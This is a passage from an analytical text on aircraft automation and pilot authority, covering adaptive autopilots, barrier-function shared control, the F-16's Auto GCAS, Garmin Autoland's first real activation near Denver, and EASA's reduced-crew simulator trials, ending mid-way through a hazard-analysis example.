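In the supervisory design, the adaptive autopilot never disconnects. It adjusts its own settings in flight as the aircraft's behaviour changes, and after a failure the pilot helps by supplying two numbers.

One is an estimate of how much effect the control surfaces still have, from 1 for normal to 0 for none. The other, μ, determines how strongly the autopilot avoids its limits. If it calculates a deflection d beyond L, the edge of the buffer, it commands

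u = (d + μL) ÷ (1 + μ)

Suppose the limit is 3, L is 2.25 and the autopilot calculates 4. With μ at 1, the command is 3.13, so the surface still hits its stop. With μ at 5 it is 2.54, and with μ at 20 it is 2.33. A larger μ preserves more reserve, but the aircraft follows its commanded path less closely. Eraslan and colleagues call this loss of accuracy "graceful command degradation" and want the pilot to choose the balance between reserve and accuracy.

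Ten of the earlier subjects tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter. The control surfaces dropped to 20% of their original effectiveness, and later in the flight to 15%. Coloured lines and sounds signalled each failure and its severity. The subjects set μ between 1 and 20 with the joystick's throttle lever, using good values for each severity that the experimenters had taught them in training.

The altitude error rose by 0.0051 after the failures when the autopilot received only the subjects' μ, and by 0.0036 when it also received the estimate of control effectiveness. It rose by 0.10 with μ fixed at 50, and by 0.51 with an adaptive autopilot that did not receive μ. An optimal controller with fixed settings failed to track the altitude. The average CfM was 1.16 with the subjects' μ alone, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the three autopilots on their own.

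The comparison with the last two autopilots is less fair than it looks, because their altitude error was already 24.1 before any failure, against 0.006 for the others. The error is the distance from each controller's internal reference path, and in the supervisory design that path bends towards the aircraft, which probably explains much of the gap. The autopilot with μ fixed at 50 is a better comparison, but 50 is far outside the range the subjects could use. Nobody tested a fixed value within that range, or a simple table that converts severity into μ. The subjects had learned suitable values by colour, so a table might have done nearly as well, and the experiment does not show that the system needed a person.

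A program, rather than the subjects, supplied the other number by giving the autopilot an estimate with an error of 0.2. The results without this estimate came from replaying the subjects' choices of μ in a simulation. The labels "situation aware pilot" and "situation unaware pilot" therefore describe two sets of inputs to a controller and do not measure how well anyone understood the situation.

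### When faulty assistance moves its own limits

When a pilot and automation act on the controls together, a rule has to determine how much the automation may contribute. Engineers call this arbitration. Many schemes adjust the automation's share to the pilot's condition, for instance by giving more help when the pilot is working hard. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) point out a weakness in this approach.

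They start from a method they had published a year earlier, in which the command to the aircraft is the sum of the pilot's input and the automation's. They define the pilot's workload as the square of the pilot's input plus the square of its rate of change, and keep it between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit matters because too much help could leave the pilot out of the loop.

A barrier function, b, measures the distance to a limit, for example the upper workload limit minus the current workload. It is positive on the safe side. At each moment, a filter finds the assistance closest to what the automation requests that also satisfies

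ḃ + γb ≥ 0

where ḃ is the rate of change of b and γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, b may fall quickly. Close to it, b may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. The filter always has a solution, because the method is built so that zero assistance satisfies every condition.

In the earlier version, the limits depended on the current state of the assisted aircraft. Faulty assistance would push the aircraft off course, and the pilot's response would change the workload. The limits would shift with the new state, and the filter might then accept even more faulty assistance. Something similar probably happened on Flight 447 when the flight director took the existing climb as its target.

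Uzun and Yildiz therefore calculate the limits from a simulated flight in which the same pilot model flies the same task with no assistance. The simulation starts from the aircraft's actual state when the assistance engages, and the automation cannot influence it afterwards. A further barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. If e is the difference between their states, the condition is

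eᵀWe ≤ η²

The matrix W weights the differences by their effect on workload, and η sets how far the aircraft may stray. Because the two flights are never identical, the method also calculates the largest workload discrepancy that this condition allows and widens the limits accordingly. Uzun and Yildiz prove that an aircraft that starts within all the limits stays within them, provided the models are correct.

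The method was tested on a simplified F-16 following a changing pitch angle. A mathematical model replaced the pilot, and the assistance was a copy of that model. The test then introduced four faults: a growing bias, a frozen command, a reversed command and a command 35 times too strong. The figures are changes in tracking error relative to the pilot model flying alone, whose error was about 3.5 degrees.

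| Assistance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault. Its limits stayed fixed under the drifting command, unlike those of the earlier method, which shifted. But the filter cannot distinguish faulty assistance from good assistance, so it restricts both, and more than half of the normal benefit is lost. A larger η would probably restore some of that benefit but let more of a fault through.

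### What certification would still require

Eraslan and colleagues describe their laptop experiments as a first step and call for high-fidelity simulators and more participants with flying experience. Uzun and Yildiz used no human subjects. Neither study measured how often a pilot would miss a failure, the figure that pilot credit depends on.

Both designs would also introduce new failures. A false CfM signal could hand control back when nothing was wrong, and a missing one could delay a necessary takeover. A manufacturer would have to cover both failures in its section 25.1309 assessment. An adaptive autopilot makes this harder because its settings change in flight, so engineers cannot test every version in advance. Eraslan and colleagues say that the control signals stay bounded for any aircraft that is stable without its control system, but for other aircraft only if the starting conditions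 lie within a certain range. They omit the proof and do not calculate the range for the F-16, which was designed with reduced natural stability.

Section 25.1302 poses another problem because it requires behaviour that a crew can predict. The subjects learned that values of μ suited to single failures no longer worked when two failures combined. It is hard to see how an airline crew could choose the right value during an emergency, or why the captain should be held responsible for a wrong one.

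The barrier method depends on knowing the aircraft's state exactly. In all four simulated faults, the automation's command was wrong but the measurements were right, whereas in the Flight 447 and 737 MAX accidents the measurements were wrong. The simulation also had no turbulence. A real gust would move the aircraft away from its simulated twin, and the filter might treat the difference as caused by the automation and cut useful help.

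The filter's guarantee also depends on the pilot. Uzun and Yildiz assume that a well-trained pilot keeps the aircraft stable alone, so the filter can always fall back on zero assistance. A certification authority would need evidence for this assumption more than for any other, and its tests would have to include crews who do not expect the failure and do not know which instruments to believe.

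## Automation that takes control by itself: ground-collision avoidance and emergency landing

Uzun and Yildiz's control filter relies on a pilot who can keep the aircraft stable alone. Two systems already in service instead cover cases in which the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or too busy to react, and both take control without the pilot's permission. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot within seconds. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for small private and business aircraft, flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it.

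### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot respond. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such accidents and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths.

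The computer continually works out where the aircraft would go if an automatic recovery began at that moment. It takes the position, speed, bank and dive angle from the navigation system, simulates the whole manoeuvre, including the height lost while the aircraft rolls upright, and compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain. When the simulated recovery is about to breach a set margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot. Chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the automatic recovery approaches. The pilot can prevent the recovery by pulling up in time, or stop it by holding a paddle switch on the stick.

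Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a case in which the recovery of a student pilot's F-16 began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight test base, describes what appears to be the same incident, in which a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness under high g.

At 652 knots, a 5 g pull follows a curve with a radius of roughly 2.9 kilometres, so an aircraft pulling out of a 45-degree dive loses about 2,800 feet of altitude, not counting the loss during the roll. Each second of delay adds nearly 800 feet. If the system waited three seconds for the pilot's approval, it would have to start about 2,300 feet higher, where an alert pilot might still be diving on purpose. Asking for consent would therefore cause many more unwanted alerts, and an unconscious pilot could not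 answer.

The engineers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid collisions. The first requirement means that the system must never endanger an aircraft that was safe, for instance by pulling up on faulty data or overstressing the airframe. The second rules out interference with deliberate low flying or a diving attack, so the system has to act later than an attentive pilot would normally pull up. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. This order also means accepting that some crashes will still happen when the system's data may be wrong.

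The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The account is undated, so the total may now be higher. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gave an earlier count of 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, which Defence Blog reproduces. Air Combat Command, which oversees most US-based Air Force fighter units, reports that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. The F-35 received it in 2019.

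### Inagaki's case for acting without consent

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, disagrees with the view, often held by human-factors researchers, that a person should always have final authority over automation. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he cites William Rouse's observation that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the job without it.

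Experiments partly support this. In one that Inagaki reviews, participants managed their tasks better if they decided for themselves when to switch on the automation. In another, the automation helped more if the computer decided, provided the workload rose suddenly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them.

His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V₁, the crew should stop, and above it they should continue, because too little runway is left to stop. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

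Inagaki (in Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, 1999) reports that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000, and that one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun accident or incident. In 58% of those overruns, the crew had rejected the take-off above V₁. Continuing the take-off or using the correct stopping technique could have prevented 80% of the accidents.

Inagaki compares the expected loss of each way of deciding, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. He concludes that the pilot should decide well below V₁, and that the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V₁ if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

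A simplified calculation with invented costs shows why. Suppose that half of all engine warnings are false, and that the computer stops the aircraft immediately whenever it receives a warning.

Well below V₁, stopping costs 1 unit. The pilot recognises 80% of false warnings and continues at no cost, but also dismisses 5% of genuine ones. Such a mistake costs 5 units, since there is still time to stop. The pilot's expected loss is

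0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) = 0.7

The computer's loss is 1, so the pilot should decide.

Almost at V₁, a prompt stop costs 10 units. By the time the pilot has decided, the aircraft is past V₁ and should continue, which costs 10 with a failed engine and nothing with a working one. If the pilot hesitates and then stops anyway, the aircraft will probably overrun, at a cost of 200. With h as the probability of this late stop, the pilot's loss is

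200h + 5(1 − h)

| Situation | Pilot decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Well below V₁ | 0.7 | 1 |
| Almost at V₁, late stop in 1 case in 50 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Almost at V₁, late stop in 1 case in 10 | 24.5 | 10 |

The computer becomes the better choice once h, the probability of human error, exceeds about 2.6%. Certification guidance treats such probabilities as infeasible to estimate, and the threshold would change if different costs were chosen. The calculation therefore cannot settle the question without data on how real crews behave.

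An "Engine failure" warning means the pilot should stop the takeoff before V₁ and continue it after, and pilots under pressure sometimes choose the wrong action. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In an experiment by Inagaki and two colleagues, however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority moved between pilot and computer.

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that automation may act without an instruction in an emergency if the operator approved such life-saving actions beforehand. He also adds a level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation levels, at which the computer announces an action and then carries it out. The announcement is meant to prevent surprise, but the human gets no time to veto the action.

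Approval in advance is much weaker than approval of a particular action. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often approved actions they had not fully understood, even with the proposal in front of them. A pilot who approves a system before the flight knows even less about when it will act. Advance approval suits Auto GCAS fairly well because a pilot can learn its one manoeuvre and hardly ever has a reason to refuse it just above the ground. A take-off computer would be harder to approve in advance because its decision depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong.

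Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, extend the argument to cars. They point out that a machine's authority to intervene affects who should be responsible for the result.

### When the machine is wrong

One objection is that a machine able to act without consent may do so when nothing is wrong. Inagaki accepts that computers fail through faulty hardware, software errors and bad data. He adds that the crew have extra work if they must constantly watch the computer in case it intervenes.

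His take-off statistics show how reliable such a computer would have to be. Pilots reject about one take-off in 3,000, one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun, and 58% of those overruns follow a late rejection, which together give about one overrun from a late rejection in every five million take-offs. A computer that caused overruns more often than that by stopping healthy aircraft would do more harm than good, even if it prevented every late rejection by a pilot. Designers could reduce this risk by blocking automatic stops above V₁, but the block might fail if the computer's speed reading were wrong.

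The designers of ground-collision avoidance addressed this concern largely through how they ranked the requirements. The system acts so late that it has few opportunities to act wrongly. Each recovery lasts only seconds, and the pilot can stop it with a switch already within reach. The manoeuvre itself is also fairly safe, because climbing rarely endangers an aircraft flying alone, although it could in close formation. By contrast, Boeing's MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down near the ground based on data from one sensor.

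The override protects the pilot only if he or she is awake and recognises the mistake in time. Protection against bad data must therefore come mainly from designing the system to detect doubtful inputs and not take control when it finds them.

According to Air Combat Command, development tests of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system covered 103 flights and 1,670 recoveries without a failure. If the tests were representative and independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a failed recovery is about 0.18%, or one in 560. These recoveries mostly show that the system works when it is needed. The rate of unwanted recoveries has to be measured in ordinary flying, where the aircraft spends thousands of hours without needing help. Fighter Sweep reported having met no F-16 pilot who disliked the system, which suggests that it seldom gets in the way, but informal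 interviews cannot show how often it does.

### openGCAS and the civil rules

*Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, a paper from the openGCAS project, describes the obstacles to the project's aim of bringing ground-collision avoidance to civil aircraft. The designers decided against having the system ask the pilot for permission before it takes control, for much the same reasons as Inagaki. Whatever brought the aircraft into danger is probably still affecting the pilot, and a pilot busy with an emergency should not have to press another button. Yet civil aviation gives the pilot in command final authority, and a computer that flies the aircraft without explicit permission takes some of that authority away.

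If a failure of the system could destroy the aircraft, the FAA also requires the highest level of design assurance, Level A. Engineers then have to check the software in extreme detail, and according to the project's account, this work grows exponentially with complexity. To limit the work, the project proposes giving each safety system only one piloting function, such as avoiding the ground, with separate systems for stalls, bad weather and other aircraft.

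Using a separate system for each danger makes each system easier to check, but their commands may conflict. If one system commands a climb to clear a ridge while another commands a descent to avoid traffic, a further rule is needed to determine which command the aircraft follows. That rule needs checking too, and it has to cover combinations of dangers that the separate systems were designed to ignore.

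A safety assessment counts the accidents a system might cause but not those it prevents. Suppose that one type of aircraft flies into terrain once per million hours. A new system prevents nine in ten of these accidents, but its own failures cause one fatal crash per hundred million hours. The system would save 90 aircraft for every one it destroyed, yet its failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would be ten times the airliner limit for a catastrophic failure. The limits for small aeroplanes are looser, but the method is the same.

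This strictness makes sense because a manufacturer can easily overestimate how many accidents its product will prevent, and passengers did not agree to exchange one risk for another. An air force can make that exchange more freely because it approves its own aircraft and its fighter pilots have ejection seats. A civil system would also need a gentler recovery. At the same speed, a pull-up at an airliner's 2.5 g limit needs about 2.7 times as much height as one at 5 g, so the computer would have to act earlier and would interrupt pilots more often.

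### How Garmin certified Autoland

Garmin avoided much of this problem by assuming that the pilot was already incapacitated. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to a 1999 Learjet accident that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The cabin lost pressure, the pilots became incapacitated, and the aircraft flew on for hours before crashing in South Dakota.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing one button. It can also start by itself, for example after prolonged use of Emergency Descent Mode, another Garmin function that lowers the aircraft when cabin pressure is abnormally low. The system first holds the wings level and controls the speed, or climbs if terrain is close. Meanwhile, it chooses an airport based on runway size, wind, rain and other factors. It then flies the approach, lands, keeps to the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down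 the engines.

A pilot cancels Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel, and then has to fly the aircraft or set up the ordinary autopilot. Garmin expected the users to be passengers, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic control, to keep their hands away from the controls and the disconnect button.

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, but they rely on double or triple sets of equipment and suitably equipped runways. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting the airliner standard would have put Garmin's emergency landing system out of reach of most small aircraft. Garmin argued that a flight without a working pilot was "post-catastrophic", with very little chance of ending well. The FAA and its European counterpart broadly accepted this as grounds for relaxing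 some requirements, but neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which ones. The first approval came in 2020, after six years of flight testing.

The argument for Autoland depends on no one on board being able to fly the aircraft. If, for illustration, one automatic landing in 1,000 ended in a fatal crash, Autoland would reduce the risk of death from near certainty to 0.1% for passengers whose only pilot is unconscious. But if two fit pilots in the same aircraft would crash fatally in one of 100,000 emergency landings, leaving Autoland on would make their passengers' risk a hundred times higher.

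The approved flight manual for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA says partly incapacitated pilots may also use it. Autoland can be activated by a button or an automatic trigger, but neither can determine the crew's condition.

### The landing near Denver in December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed safely. Garmin confirmed that this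 was the first use of Autoland in a real emergency.

The pilots were not incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they had deliberately left the system on because the situation was complex, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. It cited the pilot in command's right to depart from the rules in an emergency. AVweb's headline, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, is misleading. Flying magazine reports that the operator's chief executive told CBS the system had activated on its own, so the crew only decided not to cancel it.

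Other evidence supports parts of this account. Flying reports that a pilot told air traffic control about the pressurisation problem, and a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's crew on the radio. According to AIN, the aircraft flew home the next day at 11,000 feet, which is low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin. The crew's reasons are harder to check, because the only explanation came from their employer and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight. The FAA said it was investigating but had not given any findings.

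If the operator is right, the automatic trigger activated as if the crew were unconscious when they were in fact working. Any design that treats a lack of intervention as a sign of incapacity has this weakness, because pilots who are wearing masks, working through a problem and content with the automatic descent may leave the controls alone, just as unconscious pilots would. The false radio message also misled controllers about what was happening on board. One of the pilots said that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and another voice on the radio said that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

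Keeping Autoland on may have been sensible, since it left the crew free to monitor their oxygen and the aircraft. But they lacked the information to supervise it well. The flight manual describes Autoland only in general terms, with little about how it might fail and no mention that it cannot abandon a landing and go around. It is also unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who remain conscious while Autoland flies. The crew had the authority to disconnect it at any moment, but they might not have known in time that they should.

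The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told the publication that automating a whole function is generally safer than dividing it between a person and a machine, because this removes many opportunities for misunderstanding. Autoland automates the whole function, but having two conscious pilots aboard meant it was again divided between people and a machine.

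Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event. The company could let a conscious crew use the radio normally, or require a clearer sign that nobody is responding before Autoland starts. A longer wait would reduce false activations but might delay help for an unconscious crew. Better displays and training would help pilots supervise the system, but promoting supervised use would weaken Garmin's argument for the lower standard.

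Pilots may come to use Autoland this way whatever the manual allows. The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Pilots were criticised at first for using the parachute when they might have landed normally, but its use is now accepted, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives.

Reliable Robotics is building an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that will stay engaged from taxi to landing on ordinary flights, with a pilot on board at first. The company cannot assume that the pilot is incapacitated, so the autopilot has to meet the normal safety requirements for small aeroplanes as well as the existing standards for automatic landing. Brandon Suarez, one of its vice presidents, said that much of the company's work concerns the interface, particularly what information and controls a pilot needs to be fairly held accountable for the flight.

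## One pilot and an automated crew member

Garmin won approval for Autoland by assuming that nobody on board could fly. Aircraft manufacturers have also proposed airliners in which one healthy pilot flies with automation instead of a second pilot. The safety case for such an aircraft has to cover everything the second pilot would do, from working the radio to noticing that the other pilot has fallen ill.

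European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA has studied two proposals that would change this. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board. EASA requires both to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

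### The manufacturers' case

EASA's description of the rulemaking task, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, gives the industry's argument that new technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supports pilots better. Cruise is also usually the quietest part of a flight. Airlines now put extra pilots on very long flights so that the crew can take turns resting, and the manufacturers want to reduce the number of extra pilots.

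Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, note that airliner crews have shrunk from five people to two in about fifty years. They wrote the review partly from within COMAC, the Chinese airliner manufacturer. They report that supporters of single-pilot flight expect smaller cockpits, lighter aircraft and relief from a shortage of pilots. The comparison with earlier crew reductions is limited, however, because equipment could take over the separate jobs of navigators and flight engineers, and each remaining pilot still had a colleague who could check the flying.

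The savings from extended minimum-crew operations would depend on the legal limits on pilots' working hours. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no sign that regulators would relax these limits and therefore expected no such savings. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says the concept's purpose is to stretch the limits. The association's reading seems more plausible, because the report itself defines the concept as extending flight time through rest on board. Without longer flights or fewer pilots, an airline would have little reason to pay for the new equipment.

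### The European simulator trials

EASA commissioned the research from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. The researchers first described how two pilots handle situations such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger. They then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. Their evidence came from published studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

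Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. The pilot flying alone had to decide when to call the captain back. Four of the nine did so after the first or second call from the cabin and had less to do alone than the other five, who waited until the heart attack made a diversion unavoidable.

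Workload was moderate for most of the pilots. On a scale of ten, the median rating for mental demand was 3 while the pilot was alone and 4 after the captain returned, although one pilot gave 8.5 for the time alone. A second scenario, with two hydraulic failures, could produce a high workload, and the final report concludes that a lone pilot could complete all the recovery actions only with a working autopilot.

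The loss of cross-checking was more worrying. One lone pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport, and realised his mistake only when he briefed the captain. In another crew, the returning captain initially chose Lisbon, also overlooking the closure. Both crews eventually chose a different airport. A second pilot can therefore help even without being more alert or better informed than the first, because two people are less likely than one to overlook a notice.

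The experiment also put the captains in an odd legal position. The resting pilot was always the pilot in command, who by law has final authority and responsibility for the flight but can exercise neither while asleep. The procedure then barred the captain from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after the wake-up call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking. During that time, the captain was still responsible for the flight but had no authority over it. Five of the nine captains broke the rule by entering data into the aircraft's systems or joining in the decision early. They had waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar and had not slept, so the trial shows how hard the rule is to follow but does not measure how impaired a woken captain would be.

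### Waking a pilot for an engine fire

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) let first officers sleep in their cockpit seats while the captains flew alone. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. Two crews completed the planned two-and-a-half-hour segment and had an engine fire later, when both pilots were awake. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, the captain woke the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

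| Average minutes from fire warning | Fire after a completed rest (2 crews) | Fire just after waking (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pushes the fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Crew discharges first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Crew discharges second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Crew clears the warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, a task that isn't urgent. But in one of the three crews with a newly woken pilot, the first officer did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. The trial is too small to estimate how often this would happen, since one in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The researchers had planned for ten crews, each flying both versions, but could not recruit enough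 pilots.

The pilot who stayed awake may be a greater problem than the one woken from rest. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start and a ban on caffeine probably made them more tired than they would be on many flights, but long-haul crews also fly through the night. One captain suggested that after hours alone he might be in a worse state to handle an emergency than the colleague he had just woken.

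Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, according to published studies, which is longer than the recovery periods in either experiment. Some failures allow far less time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

### Noticing that the pilot is incapacitated

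In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot monitors the other without any special equipment. The final report cites a 1971 study in which pilots took about 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues want any replacement for this monitoring to work as well, and found no single instrument that could measure every kind of impairment. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but may be unreliable in some lighting or when the pilot wears glasses. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time.

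Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. A pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait an average of seven and a half minutes to be found, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

The final report gives the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 65 as about 10⁻⁶, but does not specify whether this is per flight hour. If it is, and if an unnoticed collapse would lead to a catastrophe, the detection system, autopilot and sleeping colleague together must fail no more than once in 1,000 collapses to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹. Confirming that by trial would take about 3,000 staged collapses without a failure. Partial incapacitation is harder to detect and, if it includes drowsiness, much more common.

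The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in during planned segments of up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

### No proof of equivalent safety

Rutten and colleagues concluded that extended minimum-crew operations cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. Their main reasons were incapacitation, sleep inertia and cross-checking. This is a weaker conclusion than finding the concept unsafe. The manufacturers had given no details of the systems they planned, so the crews in the trials flew in simulators of existing cockpits. The experiments therefore measured what happens when a pilot leaves, but not how well new automation could compensate for the absence. The burden of proof still lies with those who want the change, and because they withheld the details, the researchers could not take into account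 any safety benefit from the planned systems.

EASA accepted the conclusion and turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two pilots, with functions that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. The 2025 edition of its European safety plan reflects this change. EASA would consider flights with fewer pilots only if the technology proved its benefit in normal service. This order is sensible because a monitor that misses a drowsy pilot does less harm when another pilot is present. Flights with two pilots can show how often the monitor and the other pilot disagree, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

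Pilots' unions oppose both concepts. The American union ALPA argues that two pilots catch each other's errors, share the work, make better decisions and learn from each other. Simons and Maher (2025) object on medical grounds that data from today's long flights with extra pilots cannot predict how boredom and sleep inertia would affect a reduced crew. Pilots welcomed the European study as validation but called it "not a final verdict". Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributes this reaction to the international pilots' federation IFALPA, while FLYER attributes it to the European Cockpit Association. The unions are also defending jobs, and the manufacturers hope to sell aircraft, but the simulator results support several of the unions' technical points.

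### When the automation is the other crew member

Single-pilot operations have no second pilot resting on board who could be called to the cockpit, but a ground station could take over some of that pilot's work. Xu and colleagues report that in simulator studies, most pilots found the workload of flying alone acceptable in normal conditions but clearly higher than with a colleague in emergencies, and that many researchers have abandoned designs without ground support. There are still no rules for who would have final authority, including whether a copilot on the ground would have the captain's powers when the captain leaves the cockpit.

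The rest of the work would go to automation on board. Alves and colleagues point out in their study for NASA that this does not fit present assurance methods, which rely on automation handing difficult situations back to the pilots. With two pilots, one can fly while the other diagnoses the fault. If the automation is the second crew member and hands back control, the human has to do both jobs. They name four challenges. One of them, Rushby, explains these with examples from accidents in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, where he calls the automated crew member "the box".

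Today's automation does separate tasks, such as holding an altitude or following a route, and the pilot integrates them into a safe flight. An automated copilot would also have to talk to controllers, interpret the weather, monitor the pilot and help organise an evacuation. These tasks require an assessment of the whole situation, whereas an autopilot can hold altitude without any information about a life-threatening medical emergency on board.

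The second challenge is crew resource management, the discipline of sharing tasks and listening to one another. Airlines developed it after a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978 while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. Rushby argues that explaining a decision is not enough in an emergency, because the human is often fixed on a wrong idea. Also in 1978, an Air India captain rolled a Boeing 747 into the sea off Mumbai after his attitude display had failed. Telling such a captain the correct bank angle may not help if he believes his own display. The automated crew member would need to model what the captain believes, then work out which belief was wrong and what evidence might change it.

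But sometimes the human is right. When an engine on a Qantas A380 exploded near Singapore in 2010, the checklists directed the crew to transfer fuel, but the crew declined because they doubted that the damaged fuel system could do so safely. An automated crew member that always persuaded or overruled the pilot would have been dangerous in that situation.

It is hard to decide whether the pilot or the automation should prevail when they disagree. If the pilot can always overrule it, the automation could not have saved the Air India flight from a captain who would not listen, but giving it the final say means a false reading may override a pilot who has understood the situation. Giving the automation authority only over a few well-defined dangers, as in ground-collision avoidance, limits the harm of a wrong intervention but leaves most disagreements to persuasion. Alves and colleagues, who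 wanted a pilot override, see a particular weakness in the possibility that the pilot and the automation may come to have different pictures of the aircraft's state.

Rushby calls the third challenge "never give up". At the least, the automation should hand over control as pilots do, with one saying "your airplane" and the other "my airplane". It should then keep helping, even with inconsistent data or in conditions its designers didn't foresee. On Air France 447, such automation could have held pitch and thrust. In 1989, the crew of a United DC-10 that had lost all hydraulic power used the engines to steer it to Sioux City, and more than half of those aboard survived. Ordinary certification standards don't cover this kind of flying. Rushby warns that a special mode for it must not excuse weak normal automation or activate by accident. Autoland's activation over Colorado with two conscious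 pilots aboard was a mild example of accidental activation.

The fourth challenge is that designers would probably build parts of such a system with machine learning. They would train a program on examples rather than specify exactly what it must do, and they could not easily inspect how it works.

### A hazard analysis of the landing gear

To look for dangers that arise between crew members, Alves and colleagues use Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control and does not assume that any part has broken. They apply it to lowering the landing gear. The method has four steps, shown here with simplified entries for illustration:

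1. The analysts list accidents and the hazards that lead to them. One hazard is touching down before the wheels have locked.
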